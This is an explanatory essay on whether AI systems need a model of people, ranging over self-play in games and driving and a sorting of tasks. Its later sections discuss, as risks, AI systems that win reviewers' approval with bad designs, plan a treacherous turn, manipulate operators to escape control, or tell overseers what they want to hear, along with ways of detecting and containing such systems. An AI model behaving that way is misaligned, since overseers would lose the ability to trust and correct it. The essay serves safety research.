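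The model also learned to add two numbers. At first it gave its most common outputs, and then it copied earlier numbers. When this failed, its predictions became much less confident. It began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half after eight. Models that had trained on random programs did not learn these tasks.

No amount of such practice would teach the learner that Paris is the capital of France. A universal Turing machine can output an encyclopedia, but only if its program already contains the facts, and the generator is no more likely to produce that program than an equally long one in which all the facts are false. Nor would the learner pick up what words mean, or conventions such as the stop signs that Gigaflow's designers had to write into their reward. Such a learner therefore begins without a human model, but it also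 lacks most of the knowledge that makes a chatbot useful.

Researchers can also design the artificial data source themselves, an approach called procedural pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with text from randomly generated grammars, which build long strings of symbols by nesting shorter ones. The grammars worked better for web text and program code, which are similar in structure to the grammars' output, while self-play worked better for images, music and speech. Human knowledge of the target data still helped, but through the design of the grammars rather than through examples.

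Other researchers have tried training models on music, random computations and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbours. Cowsik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that patterns can transfer from one kind of data to another. Much of this work uses artificial data to prepare models for natural data.

Their own results support this use. They took a self-play learner with 24.4 million weights, continued its training on natural data and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. The self-play learner finished training after 320 million bytes of audio, compared with 496 million for the other network, and after 421 million bytes of images, compared with 588 million. It also learned faster from text. These savings don't count the computation used for self-play, and the gap in performance between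 the two networks had narrowed considerably by the end. Artificial data used this way reduces the amount of human text a model needs, but the model still learns about people from the text it receives.

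## Which tasks need a model of people

A system without a model of people is useful only for tasks that don't require one. Whether a task involves people is not a reliable way to identify these tasks. A chess program can beat people without understanding them, while planning a bus network looks like a technical problem but depends on what passengers want. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains part of the difference.

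### Opponents and partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the game is fair, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. Real programs only approximate such a solution, as KataGo's losses showed, but they don't need to know what their opponents are like.

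This safety has a price. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, this averages 0 against everyone. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns, per round,

0.5 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25

Over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player who exploits the opponent's habit by always playing paper gains 25 points on average, while an equilibrium player gains none. But an opponent who notices this can switch to scissors and win every round. In a contest between two sides, a model of people can increase a player's score, but a player can be strong without one.

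In cooperation, unlike competition, a partner's surprising move can hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games in which an AI moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses the move that could earn both players 8, but the person doesn't follow the plan and they get 1, the worst result available.

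This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If copies of an agent in self-play choose A even slightly more often, say 51% of the time, choosing A scores 0.51 on average and choosing B scores 0.49, so training makes A more common until every copy chooses it. Another training run might settle on B. An agent that always chooses A scores 1 with its copies and 0 with people who choose B. If a job involved ten such conventions and training settled each one at random, the agent would match a particular group of people on all ten in only one of 1,024 runs, on average.

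More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent already cooperates perfectly with its copies. Bakhtin and colleagues consider language the clearest example. Agents that developed a language from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simple version of the video game Overcooked, which Strouse and colleagues later adapted for their cooking experiment. In the game, two cooks earn 20 points for every onion soup they serve. Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of similar agents. For comparison, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and trained an agent to work well with that network.

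Sixty people each played with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two types. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two in the rest.

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on both cooks walking in one particular direction, and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The differences were smaller with real people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around these habits.

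Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitation might have helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations, and not because it resembled people. They thought this was unlikely, but Strouse and colleagues later showed that variety can provide much of the benefit. Their cooking agent, which trained without human data, depended on having training partners at several levels of skill. Leaving out the untrained and half-trained partners cut its deliveries with a simulated human partner from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7. Increasing the number of independently trained partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and going to 128 added almost nothing.

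*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) extended the idea with an agent, CoMeDi, that prepares for partners with deliberately different conventions. In a study of 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score for playing with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen, though the result was only just statistically significant.

These experiments don't show that training with varied partners is better than training with a good human model. Strouse and colleagues compared their method with an imitation model trained on half of only 25 recorded games. Their method also requires a known, fixed reward. All the practice partners were rewarded for delivering the same soup, even if they went about it differently.

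*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method ignores this preference and adds onions, producing a mixed soup that nobody ordered. Practising with many partners can prepare an agent for different ways of reaching a goal, but the agent also has to learn what the person's goal is.

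### Inventing a code in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a limited number of hints about colours and numbers so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Good players read more into a hint than its literal content. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. This convention works well between copies of the same agent, but no person would immediately understand it.

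A method called Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages such arbitrary codes without using human data. If swapping two colours leaves the rules unchanged, the training procedure sometimes swaps them for one partner but not the other. It looks for the policy with the best average score across these relabellings:

maximise over π: E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ]

Here φ is a random relabelling and J is the team's score. A code that relies on the word "red" fails when the relabelling turns the partner's red into blue, so training favours hints whose meaning doesn't depend on a particular colour.

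Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine. Since those nine are otherwise identical, two independently trained agents match about once in nine attempts and average 0.11 points. Agents trained with Other-Play both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, so they score 0.9 every time.

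In preliminary tests of Hanabi with human partners, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents. The method works when the rules make one option stand out. An agent can't use it to work out which side of the road people drive on, because that convention is historical. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded in 2022 that methods of this kind had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with humans in large cooperative games.

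### Diplomacy with and without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents any player from winning without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if both players write matching orders without seeing each other's.

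Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy that has the same map and rules but is zero-sum. In 26 games against top human players, DORA scored 78% on average after a correction for luck. Although DORA was superhuman, a program trained specifically to exploit it won 86–90% of their games.

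The results were very different in the seven-player game. The table shows how one copy of a program scored against six copies of another. The single copy would score 14.3% if the two programs were equally strong. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). SearchBot is a stronger program that also learned from human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
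|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA's method, starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well against DipNet, so its unfamiliar style wasn't always a handicap. But it scored below average against SearchBot, and SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also poor partners for each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each DORA probably learned its own conventions, much like the agents that choose A or B.

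Starting from human games more than tripled the program's score against SearchBot. This worked best when a fixed imitation of human players always supplied the moves the program considered during training, and when training stopped early. Otherwise, self-play could gradually replace the human conventions.

A later program, Diplodocus, prevented this with a penalty. If u is the expected score of a policy π and τ is the imitation of human players, each simulated player maximises

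u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

D_KL measures how far the move probabilities in π are from those in τ, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. As the program searches more, its probability of choosing move a approaches a value proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's value.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.2 more. With λ = 1, the program chooses A 88% of the time. That falls to 55% with λ = 0.1 and 14% with λ = 0.05. The program keeps a human convention unless breaking it gains enough. Diplodocus modeled the other players as staying fairly close to human habits, and used a smaller λ for its own moves.

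Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. These results aren't directly comparable with DORA's scores above, which came from games against other programs, though the two sets are consistent. Self-play without human data was enough for the two-player game, but playing with six people required some knowledge of how people play.

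### Learning to drive without watching people

Driving is partly cooperative. Two drivers at a junction may both want to go first, but neither wants a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one. This makes the good results from Gigaflow, Apple's self-play driving simulator, surprising.

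Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used one network with six million parameters to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. They gave each road user different reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others were willing to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. A car could not observe the others' goals or reward weights, so the policy had to learn to cope with all of them. This is domain randomisation applied to drivers, similar to the varied partners in the cooking game. The full training run took less than ten days on one computer with eight GPUs, which would cost under $8,000 at the team's estimated rate.

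The table shows the policy's results. The CARLA scores, which are out of 100, appear in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*.

| Test | Who controlled the other cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, routes of 1–3 km | A rule-based program | Scores of 92, 93 and 99 on three sets of routes |
| nuPlan, short scenes from recorded traffic | A rule-based program | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes |
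| Waymax, short scenes from recorded traffic | A program that followed recorded human paths | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes |
| Long drives | Copies of the same policy | Over 3 million km between incidents |

The team reviewed the nuPlan and Waymax collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five of them. In most of the others, vehicles were already touching at the start, or other road users drove or walked into the car. The policy also scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, ahead of several methods that learn from human driving.

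Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km doesn't show that it is safer than US drivers, who average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. Every car in that test was a copy of the same policy, with its settings adjusted for safety, so any conventions the copies shared with each other but not with human drivers would have worked perfectly. None of the four tests included a live human driver. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers. *Pictura* (2026) points out that very few on-board sensors, if any, can supply such information, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training from images instead.

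Gigaflow also didn't have to discover the convention about which side of the road to use, because its designers supplied maps with the direction of each lane and a reward that encouraged cars to follow the lanes. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that without such help, an agent that only has to reach its destination safely might drive on the wrong side, sideways or in reverse.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes similar policies that learned to avoid other cars without learning which car had priority. Researchers at the University of Tartu trained them on a map of their city, with a reward that left out the convention of giving way. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, where a line marked the place to yield. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line changed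 the cars' behavior in only one encounter.

The policy treated pedestrians in a similar way. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and passed in front in 15%.

These policies had about a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow's and scored only 17 to 30 on the CARLA routes, so their results are weak evidence about the limits of self-play. But their designers could not simply add the missing rule, because they had not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car had yielded at a line, which a human passenger can usually tell at a glance.

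### What a little human driving adds

Recordings of people can supply such conventions without anyone having to define them. Half an hour of human driving data reduced the number of collisions caused by Cornelisse and colleagues' policy, which used a penalty much like that of Diplodocus. The table shows the other effects of adding recordings, which varied in length between measurements.

| Measure | Self-play only | With human recordings |
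|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish a scene | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Share of at-fault collisions above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The self-play policy rushed through narrow gaps because its reward favoured arriving early. When trained with the recordings, it kept a greater distance and yielded more often, but it also left the road more often. Adding recordings beyond the first half hour did not improve the realism score further.

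Imitation alone needed far more data. A leading imitation method caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes when trained on half an hour of recordings, and in 1.6% when trained on 52 days. Self-play seems to have taught the policy to control a car and avoid accidents, and the recordings mainly influenced which of many workable driving styles it adopted.

The "self-play only" policy still used some human data, because the starting positions and destinations in its training came from recorded traffic. The recorded cars in the tests also couldn't react to the policy. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the policies that used human recordings still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases.

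Researchers disagree about whether to add human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the difference between self-play agents' behaviour and that of humans as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards its agents for driving in ways that are likely under a large model of human drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) trains without demonstrations and argues that penalties for departing from human driving keep a policy close to the recordings instead of letting it explore. The trucking company PlusAI (2026) says that it combines self-play with real driving data and uses a separate safety system to check each path the planner proposes. Only tests among human drivers could settle the disagreement, since a style that seems odd in a recording might be easy for people to understand.

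Self-play without demonstrations still produces a limited model of people. Gigaflow's driving policy changes lanes when another car cuts in, and turns left when an oncoming car yields. It can anticipate human drivers to this extent because they also want to arrive without crashing, and their cars obey the same physics. Such a model is less reliable when behaviour depends on custom, and it can't be used to find out what a particular person wants.

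### Playing chess and teaching it

AlphaZero doesn't need a model of people to win at chess, but teaching chess requires one. The best move often doesn't predict what a beginner will play, and it may be too difficult for the beginner to understand. A teacher has to know which mistakes a pupil is likely to make and which better moves the pupil could have found.

Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same type of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games on the chess website Lichess. It was trained to predict the move a person will play, even if the move is bad. Separate versions were trained on players of different ratings, and each was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than programs designed to win.

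A half-trained self-play program would be a poor substitute for a human pupil. Half-trained copies could stand in for unskilled players in a cooking game, but a game-playing program can learn skills in a very different order from people. Ladders, a basic capturing sequence in Go, are among the first things people learn about the game, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training. A teacher who relied on such a program would misjudge what a pupil already knew.

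Strong play can still help to predict people, because people also plan ahead. Bakhtin and colleagues report that, in several games, a program that searched for good moves but stayed close to an imitation of human players predicted people better than the imitation alone. When the task is predicting people, however, the human games determine which answers are correct, which is more than providing a convention or a driving style.

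### Sorting jobs by what they require

Tasks can be sorted by whether people's behaviour affects the result and whether people's wishes or judgments determine what counts as success. If neither is true, the task has no people in it. If people affect the result but a fixed rule can score it, people are part of the task's surroundings. If their wishes or judgments determine success, people define the task.

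| Job | Class | What the system needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | No people | Nothing |
| Controlling plasma in a fusion machine | No people | Nothing |
| Predicting a protein's shape | No people | Nothing |
| Playing poker against one opponent | Surroundings | Nothing, though the opponent's habits are worth money |
| Driving a truck | Surroundings | How others move and which customs they follow |
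| Moving goods around a shared warehouse | Surroundings | Where workers are likely to walk |
| Designing a drug | People define success | Which benefits are worth which side effects |
| Planning a transit system | People define success | Where people will travel and whose needs come first |
| Teaching chess | People define success | What the pupil misunderstands |
| Caring for an elderly person | People define success | What comforts or upsets that person |
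| Deciding a legal dispute | People define success | What people consider reasonable or fair |
| Managing a team | People define success | What motivates each member |
| Persuading voters | People define success | What they believe and what might change their minds |
| Working as a general assistant | People define success | What the user meant and would approve of |

The line between tasks that need a model of people and tasks that don't isn't sharp. A truck driver who has to reassure a frightened passenger is briefly doing care work, and a mathematician choosing a research topic considers what colleagues will find interesting. Tasks also vary greatly in how much knowledge of people they require. A warehouse robot may only need to predict where someone will be in two seconds, while a good manager may have to understand why someone is unhappy.

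Like protein prediction, some steps in drug design need only a model of chemistry or biology, such as predicting how tightly a molecule binds to a protein or whether it damages the liver. But suppose one cancer drug extends life by eight months and causes constant nausea, while another extends it by five months with few side effects. No measurement of the molecules can determine which is better. For a painkiller, even the basic test of success is usually what patients say about their pain.

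*Thoughts on Human Models* uses a transit system for a new city as an example of a task that is hard even to specify without modelling people. Suppose one design gets 90% of residents to work in 20 minutes and the rest in 90, and another gets everyone there in 30. The first has the shorter average journey, 27 minutes, but the second is much better for the people with the longest journeys. A program can optimise either the average or the longest journey, but somebody has to decide which matters more. The planners must also predict how many people will give up their cars, which depends on habits as well as timetables.

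In both jobs, people could make these decisions themselves and give the system only the technical part. Chemists could ask for a molecule that binds to one protein but not to fifty others, and planners could supply a table of expected journeys and a formula for comparing designs. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes this as turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on humans. Either people or another system without a human model would have to do the conversion.

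Converting a goal into a formula can go wrong without anyone noticing. A formula based on journey times leaves out whether passengers feel safe at the station, and the program will sacrifice anything the formula omits if that saves a minute. A system that understood people might point out the omission, but otherwise the planners would have to think of it themselves.

Some jobs can hardly be divided this way. A teacher could ask a theorem prover to check a proof, but not to decide how to explain it, because a good explanation depends on what the pupil already believes. The same is true of most work in care, management and persuasion, where understanding the other person is usually the difficult part.

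## How ignorance of people could make an AI safer

A system can predict protein shapes or prove theorems without a model of people, but developers would need a reason to insist on leaving one out. Kumar and Garrabrant's reason was safety. Some of their arguments are about how people check an AI system's work, and others are about what happens when the system has a fault.

### Reviewing a design that looks good

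Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its transit network. The developers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones. Each time, the design looks sensible and comes with measurements and arguments in its favour. The developers have to decide how much these results should reassure them.

Suppose a city asks an AI to design a train network. The city wants a network that works well, but its reviewers have limited time and information, so they can only judge whether a design seems good. Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far the reviewers can trust a design that looks good depends on whether the AI models people. An AI with a good model of the reviewers can aim for their approval, and if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, it may well produce the bad one. An AI that knows only about trains and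 travel times can't deliberately aim for approval, so when its designs look good, it is more likely because they are good.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

P(good | passes) = P(passes | good) · P(good) / P(passes)

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, on the assumption that 50 of 100 designs are good and that good designs pass review 90% of the time.

| | Bad designs pass 10% of the time | Bad designs pass 60% of the time |
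|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 45 | 45 |
| Bad designs that pass | 5 | 30 |
| Share of passing designs that are good | 90% | 60% |

The higher pass rate for bad designs represents a system that has learned what reviewers like. A second review would raise the 90% to about 99%, but the 60% only to 69%, assuming the two reviewers make mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, because both would wrongly pass a design that appeals to a common human habit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. The student's marks go up but become a worse measure of what the student knows.

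A mild version of this happened at OpenAI. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a language model that learned to summarise articles from 60,000 human judgments, each a choice of the best of four summaries. The team told the reviewers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The reviewers strongly preferred the copied summaries, apparently because copying is quick to check, but the researchers thought the human summaries captured the main message better. Still, the copied summaries were accurate in 29 of the 30 cases the team checked.

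Other experiments have had worse results. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two studies in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. In all these cases, though, human approval was the training objective. A theorem prover that knew a lot about people would gain nothing by pleasing them if a proof checker decided its reward. The audit argument is therefore strongest for systems that both model people and are rewarded for gaining their approval.

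Removing the human model only partly solves the problem. If developers reject a bad design, modify the system and try again, they will eventually stop at a design that passes, whether or not it is good. Suppose ten versions all produce bad designs, and each design has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that this selection pressure exists but consider it weaker than the pressure from training, because developers revise a system far less often than training adjusts it.

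But a system that doesn't model people will also be poor at explaining its designs to them. If reviewers approved only half of the good designs for this reason, 83% of the approved designs would still be good, but the city would reject many of its best options.

### What deception requires

An AI system trying to escape human control might have to hide its activities or talk someone out of switching it off. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that both are much easier for a system with a good model of human psychology, because it could predict what mistakes people will make, what they will overlook and how they will react.

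Safety researchers especially worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while people can still stop it and turns against them once they can't. To plan such a turn, the system would need to know that people are watching and what would alarm them. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who has criticised the proposal to avoid human models, mostly accepts this argument for systems somewhat more capable than people. Shah is much less confident about far more capable systems, which might seek more resources and quickly learn about the people who control them.

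The argument that ignorance of people makes an AI safer is strongest for persuasion. A system that knows no human language and doesn't know what its operators fear or want is unlikely to talk them into anything. The argument is weaker for computer security, because a program can find a technical flaw through trial and error. For example, a simulated aircraft got a perfect landing score by overflowing a number, which required no knowledge that a programmer had made a mistake.

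A system could also reason about agents in general without knowing anything specific about humans. It might then guess that someone was running it and attack them. When an audience member raised this possibility in 2021, Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents was already frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans. Shah thought that developers who followed this plan should probably rule out both kinds of reasoning. This much stronger restriction could exclude much of self-play, since a system that practises against an opponent is learning to anticipate another agent.

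### Telling physics from people

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the proposal publicly in February 2021. By then, Garrabrant thought the original essay had left out the best argument for it, which concerns what developers could detect by inspecting a neural network. Garrabrant guessed that 20 years of serious work might let them tell whether a highly capable system was thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help them or to manipulate them.

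Two assistants might each have bad news for a user and predict that the user will be upset. One uses this prediction to phrase the news gently, and the other uses it to justify leaving the news out. An inspector who found the prediction inside either system would learn little, because any good assistant makes such predictions routinely. The same prediction would be a warning sign in a system meant to design a magnet.

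The original essay described human modelling as very close to manipulation. Garrabrant now explained that the two are close mainly because an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart. Even if a system modelled people honestly for years and never manipulated them, nobody could check that this was the case.

Even the easier check, for whether a system is thinking about people at all, doesn't exist yet. Garrabrant suggested starting from a technique for making credit scores less racist. Developers train a second network to guess an applicant's race from the internal state of the network that produces the score, and penalise the first network whenever the guess succeeds. This reduces the *mutual information* between the internal state Z and the applicant's race X:

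I(Z; X) = Σ p(z, x) · log [ p(z, x) / (p(z) p(x)) ]

The technique works because applicants differ. A comment on Paul Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) explains that it is harder to apply to knowledge of people in general because human nature is the same in every training example. If X has only one possible value, p(z, x) equals p(z), so every logarithm is zero and the formula gives zero however much the network knows about people. To measure that knowledge properly, developers would have to repeat the training in many worlds with different kinds of humans.

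Developers could instead train the second network to read the first network's internal state and answer questions about people. But the second network might learn the answers itself. If the developers gave it too little time or computing power to do that, the first network might be able to hide its information about people. Hubinger's STEM AI relies on inspection, so it would need a solution to this problem or another way to detect models of people.

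### Feedback on reasoning

Shah's main reply was that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A physics system trained with human feedback could learn very little about people, while a marketing system would need to know a lot about customers even if nobody rated its work.

Shah's example was *iterated distillation and amplification*, a training method that Christiano proposed. A person breaks a hard problem into smaller ones and hands them to AI assistants. Developers then train a new assistant to match the whole team's answers, give the person copies of the new assistant, and repeat the process with harder problems. Shah argued that if all the problems are about physics, the assistants would learn little about people.

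Garrabrant answered that the people in such a scheme also check the reasoning, and that this reveals much more about how people think. Shah agreed that process feedback depends on people, unless someone finds a way to judge reasoning without human judgment. An outcome reward can be nearly independent of people, Shah said, because a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever made it.

Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, but would increase a sales or marketing system's by perhaps 1%. Shah made these numbers up, but they are consistent with process feedback adding the same amount of information to each system. Suppose it always adds nine units. A physics system that gets one unit from its task would then have 10, and a marketing system that gets 900 units from its task would have 909. Avoiding process feedback would therefore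 keep a physics system much more ignorant of people, but would hardly affect a marketing system.

But process feedback also makes systems safer. With an outcome reward alone, a system has to discover by trial and error how to reason, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution. It may come to reason in ways that nobody understands or would have approved of. Developers of a physics system must therefore choose between supervising its reasoning, which teaches it about its supervisors, and leaving it ignorant of people but less closely supervised.

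Both researchers softened their positions. Shah had started with a stronger claim and said that the link between process feedback and human models was new to him. He also accepted that, at somewhat above human ability, a system restricted to science would be the less risky choice, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant had suggested that supervising a system's reasoning might be riskier than letting it learn to reason alone, but backed away from this during the discussion. Garrabrant concluded that the two risks were different in kind and that researchers should study both because neither approach was good enough.

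Shah and Garrabrant still disagreed about how well oversight would work. Shah expected supervisors to catch most attempts at manipulation. If they do, it is reasonable to teach a system something about its supervisors in order to check its reasoning. Garrabrant was much more pessimistic. Shah also had doubts about whether the restricted approach was practical.

### When the objective is wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a bug does less harm in a system whose objective has nothing to do with human values. They ask developers to consider all the systems they might build by accident while trying to build the intended one. Ideally, every system close to the intended design would be safe. Their toy example is a bug that reverses the sign of the objective, so that the system seeks what it should avoid. A Go program with this bug would learn to lose at Go, but a system that had learned what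 people value would learn to produce what they most dislike.

OpenAI made this mistake in 2019, while training a language model to write text that people rated highly. The objective was meant to be

r − β · D_KL(π ‖ ρ)

where r is the predicted human rating, and the second term is a penalty for straying too far from the original language model ρ. Reversing the whole formula would normally have rewarded gibberish, because moving away from ordinary language would have become a benefit. But the bug reversed the penalty as well, so in effect the model maximised

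−r − β · D_KL(π ‖ ρ)

During training, an OpenAI language model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Reviewers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. OpenAI described the result as "maximally bad output". The model could produce it only because it had learned so well what people object to.

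An objective that leaves out human values can still be harmful when reversed. A company that made drug-discovery software once deliberately set its program to search for deadly molecules. Within six hours, the program had found one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many candidates that it predicted would be deadlier. It needed data about what poisons people, but not about what they think or want. A bug in a physics or chemistry system could also be very dangerous if the system's work had physical effects.

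Kumar and Garrabrant claim that a system without a human model is less likely to cause the very worst outcomes, but not that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe through a bug. A system that pursued puzzles without limit might destroy things that people need, but it would have no reason to seek out what they fear most. Kumar and Garrabrant add that someone could try to control a system that cares about people by threatening to hurt those people, but that this would not work on a system that cares only about puzzles.

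Their last two arguments are more speculative. A very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, in which case the system could make it suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". A system that tries to predict people who pursue goals might also develop a part that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people increases this risk only slightly.

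### Limiting what a system may model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described a related design in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. The genie could understand materials and machines in any detail but could model minds only in ways its developers had approved. For example, they might let it predict where a worker will walk but not what the worker believes.

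This rule limits how the genie models other AI systems and itself, as well as human minds, partly to make it harder for the genie to improve its own design. Yudkowsky considered it one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer while leaving it capable of something world-changing. But developers would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling the AI.

Enforcing the rule would also be difficult. The developers would need to reliably detect when the genie was modelling a person, or something that people had only partly influenced, such as traffic or the price of steel. They could check each new subject by hand, but if the genie proposed one every second, they would have 86,400 to check each day.

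In a comment on Arbital, Christiano doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. Christiano argued that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This objection is serious if the AI is actively trying to harm people, but weaker if ignorance is a backup for other safety measures, just as a locked cabinet is useful even in a laboratory with careful staff.

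Christiano later considered a more specific use for ignorance. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. The AI could learn to report what it knows or to predict what a person would say. Both approaches give the same answers whenever people know the truth. But if the AI has detected a crack inside a bridge that human inspectors missed, it will report the crack if it learned the first approach and say that the bridge is sound if it learned the second.

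Training may favour the second policy if the AI already has a good model of people that it can reuse. Christiano agreed that an AI with no information about people could not take this shortcut, but thought it would always get some information, because anything people make reveals something about how they think. The AI could also learn how people see the world from the training answers, even if it knew nothing about people beforehand.

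Christiano compared keeping an AI ignorant of people to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. The approach depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people well, but was willing to return to hiding information if those methods failed.

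### Watching agents in a closed world

Ignorance of people could also help developers learn what an AI is like. People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and an AI that knew it was being tested might do the same. An agent that had only ever lived in a simulated world, and had no concept of developers, would have no reason to change its behavior to impress them. Developers could watch how it treated weaker agents when it seemed to have nothing to fear.

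Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) turns this idea into a detailed proposal. A "simbox" is a simulated world where agents grow up, cooperate and compete. The world has magic instead of technology, so that its inhabitants can invent powerful tools without ever thinking of computers. Human judges watch and score the agents' behaviour, but the agents never receive the scores. In Cannell's most dramatic test, an agent that has won power over the whole world can either keep it or give up its own life to bring all the other agents back from the dead.

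Even an agent that has never heard of computers might believe that someone is judging it. Cannell worries about religion, because an agent that expected a reward in the afterlife could behave well for selfish reasons. Designers would therefore have to create cultures without such beliefs, or with gods who don't care about kindness.

The idea has become more relevant since David Silver, who plans to build superintelligence in simulation, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, as Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reports. Developers who train agents in simulation could observe them before giving them access to the real world.

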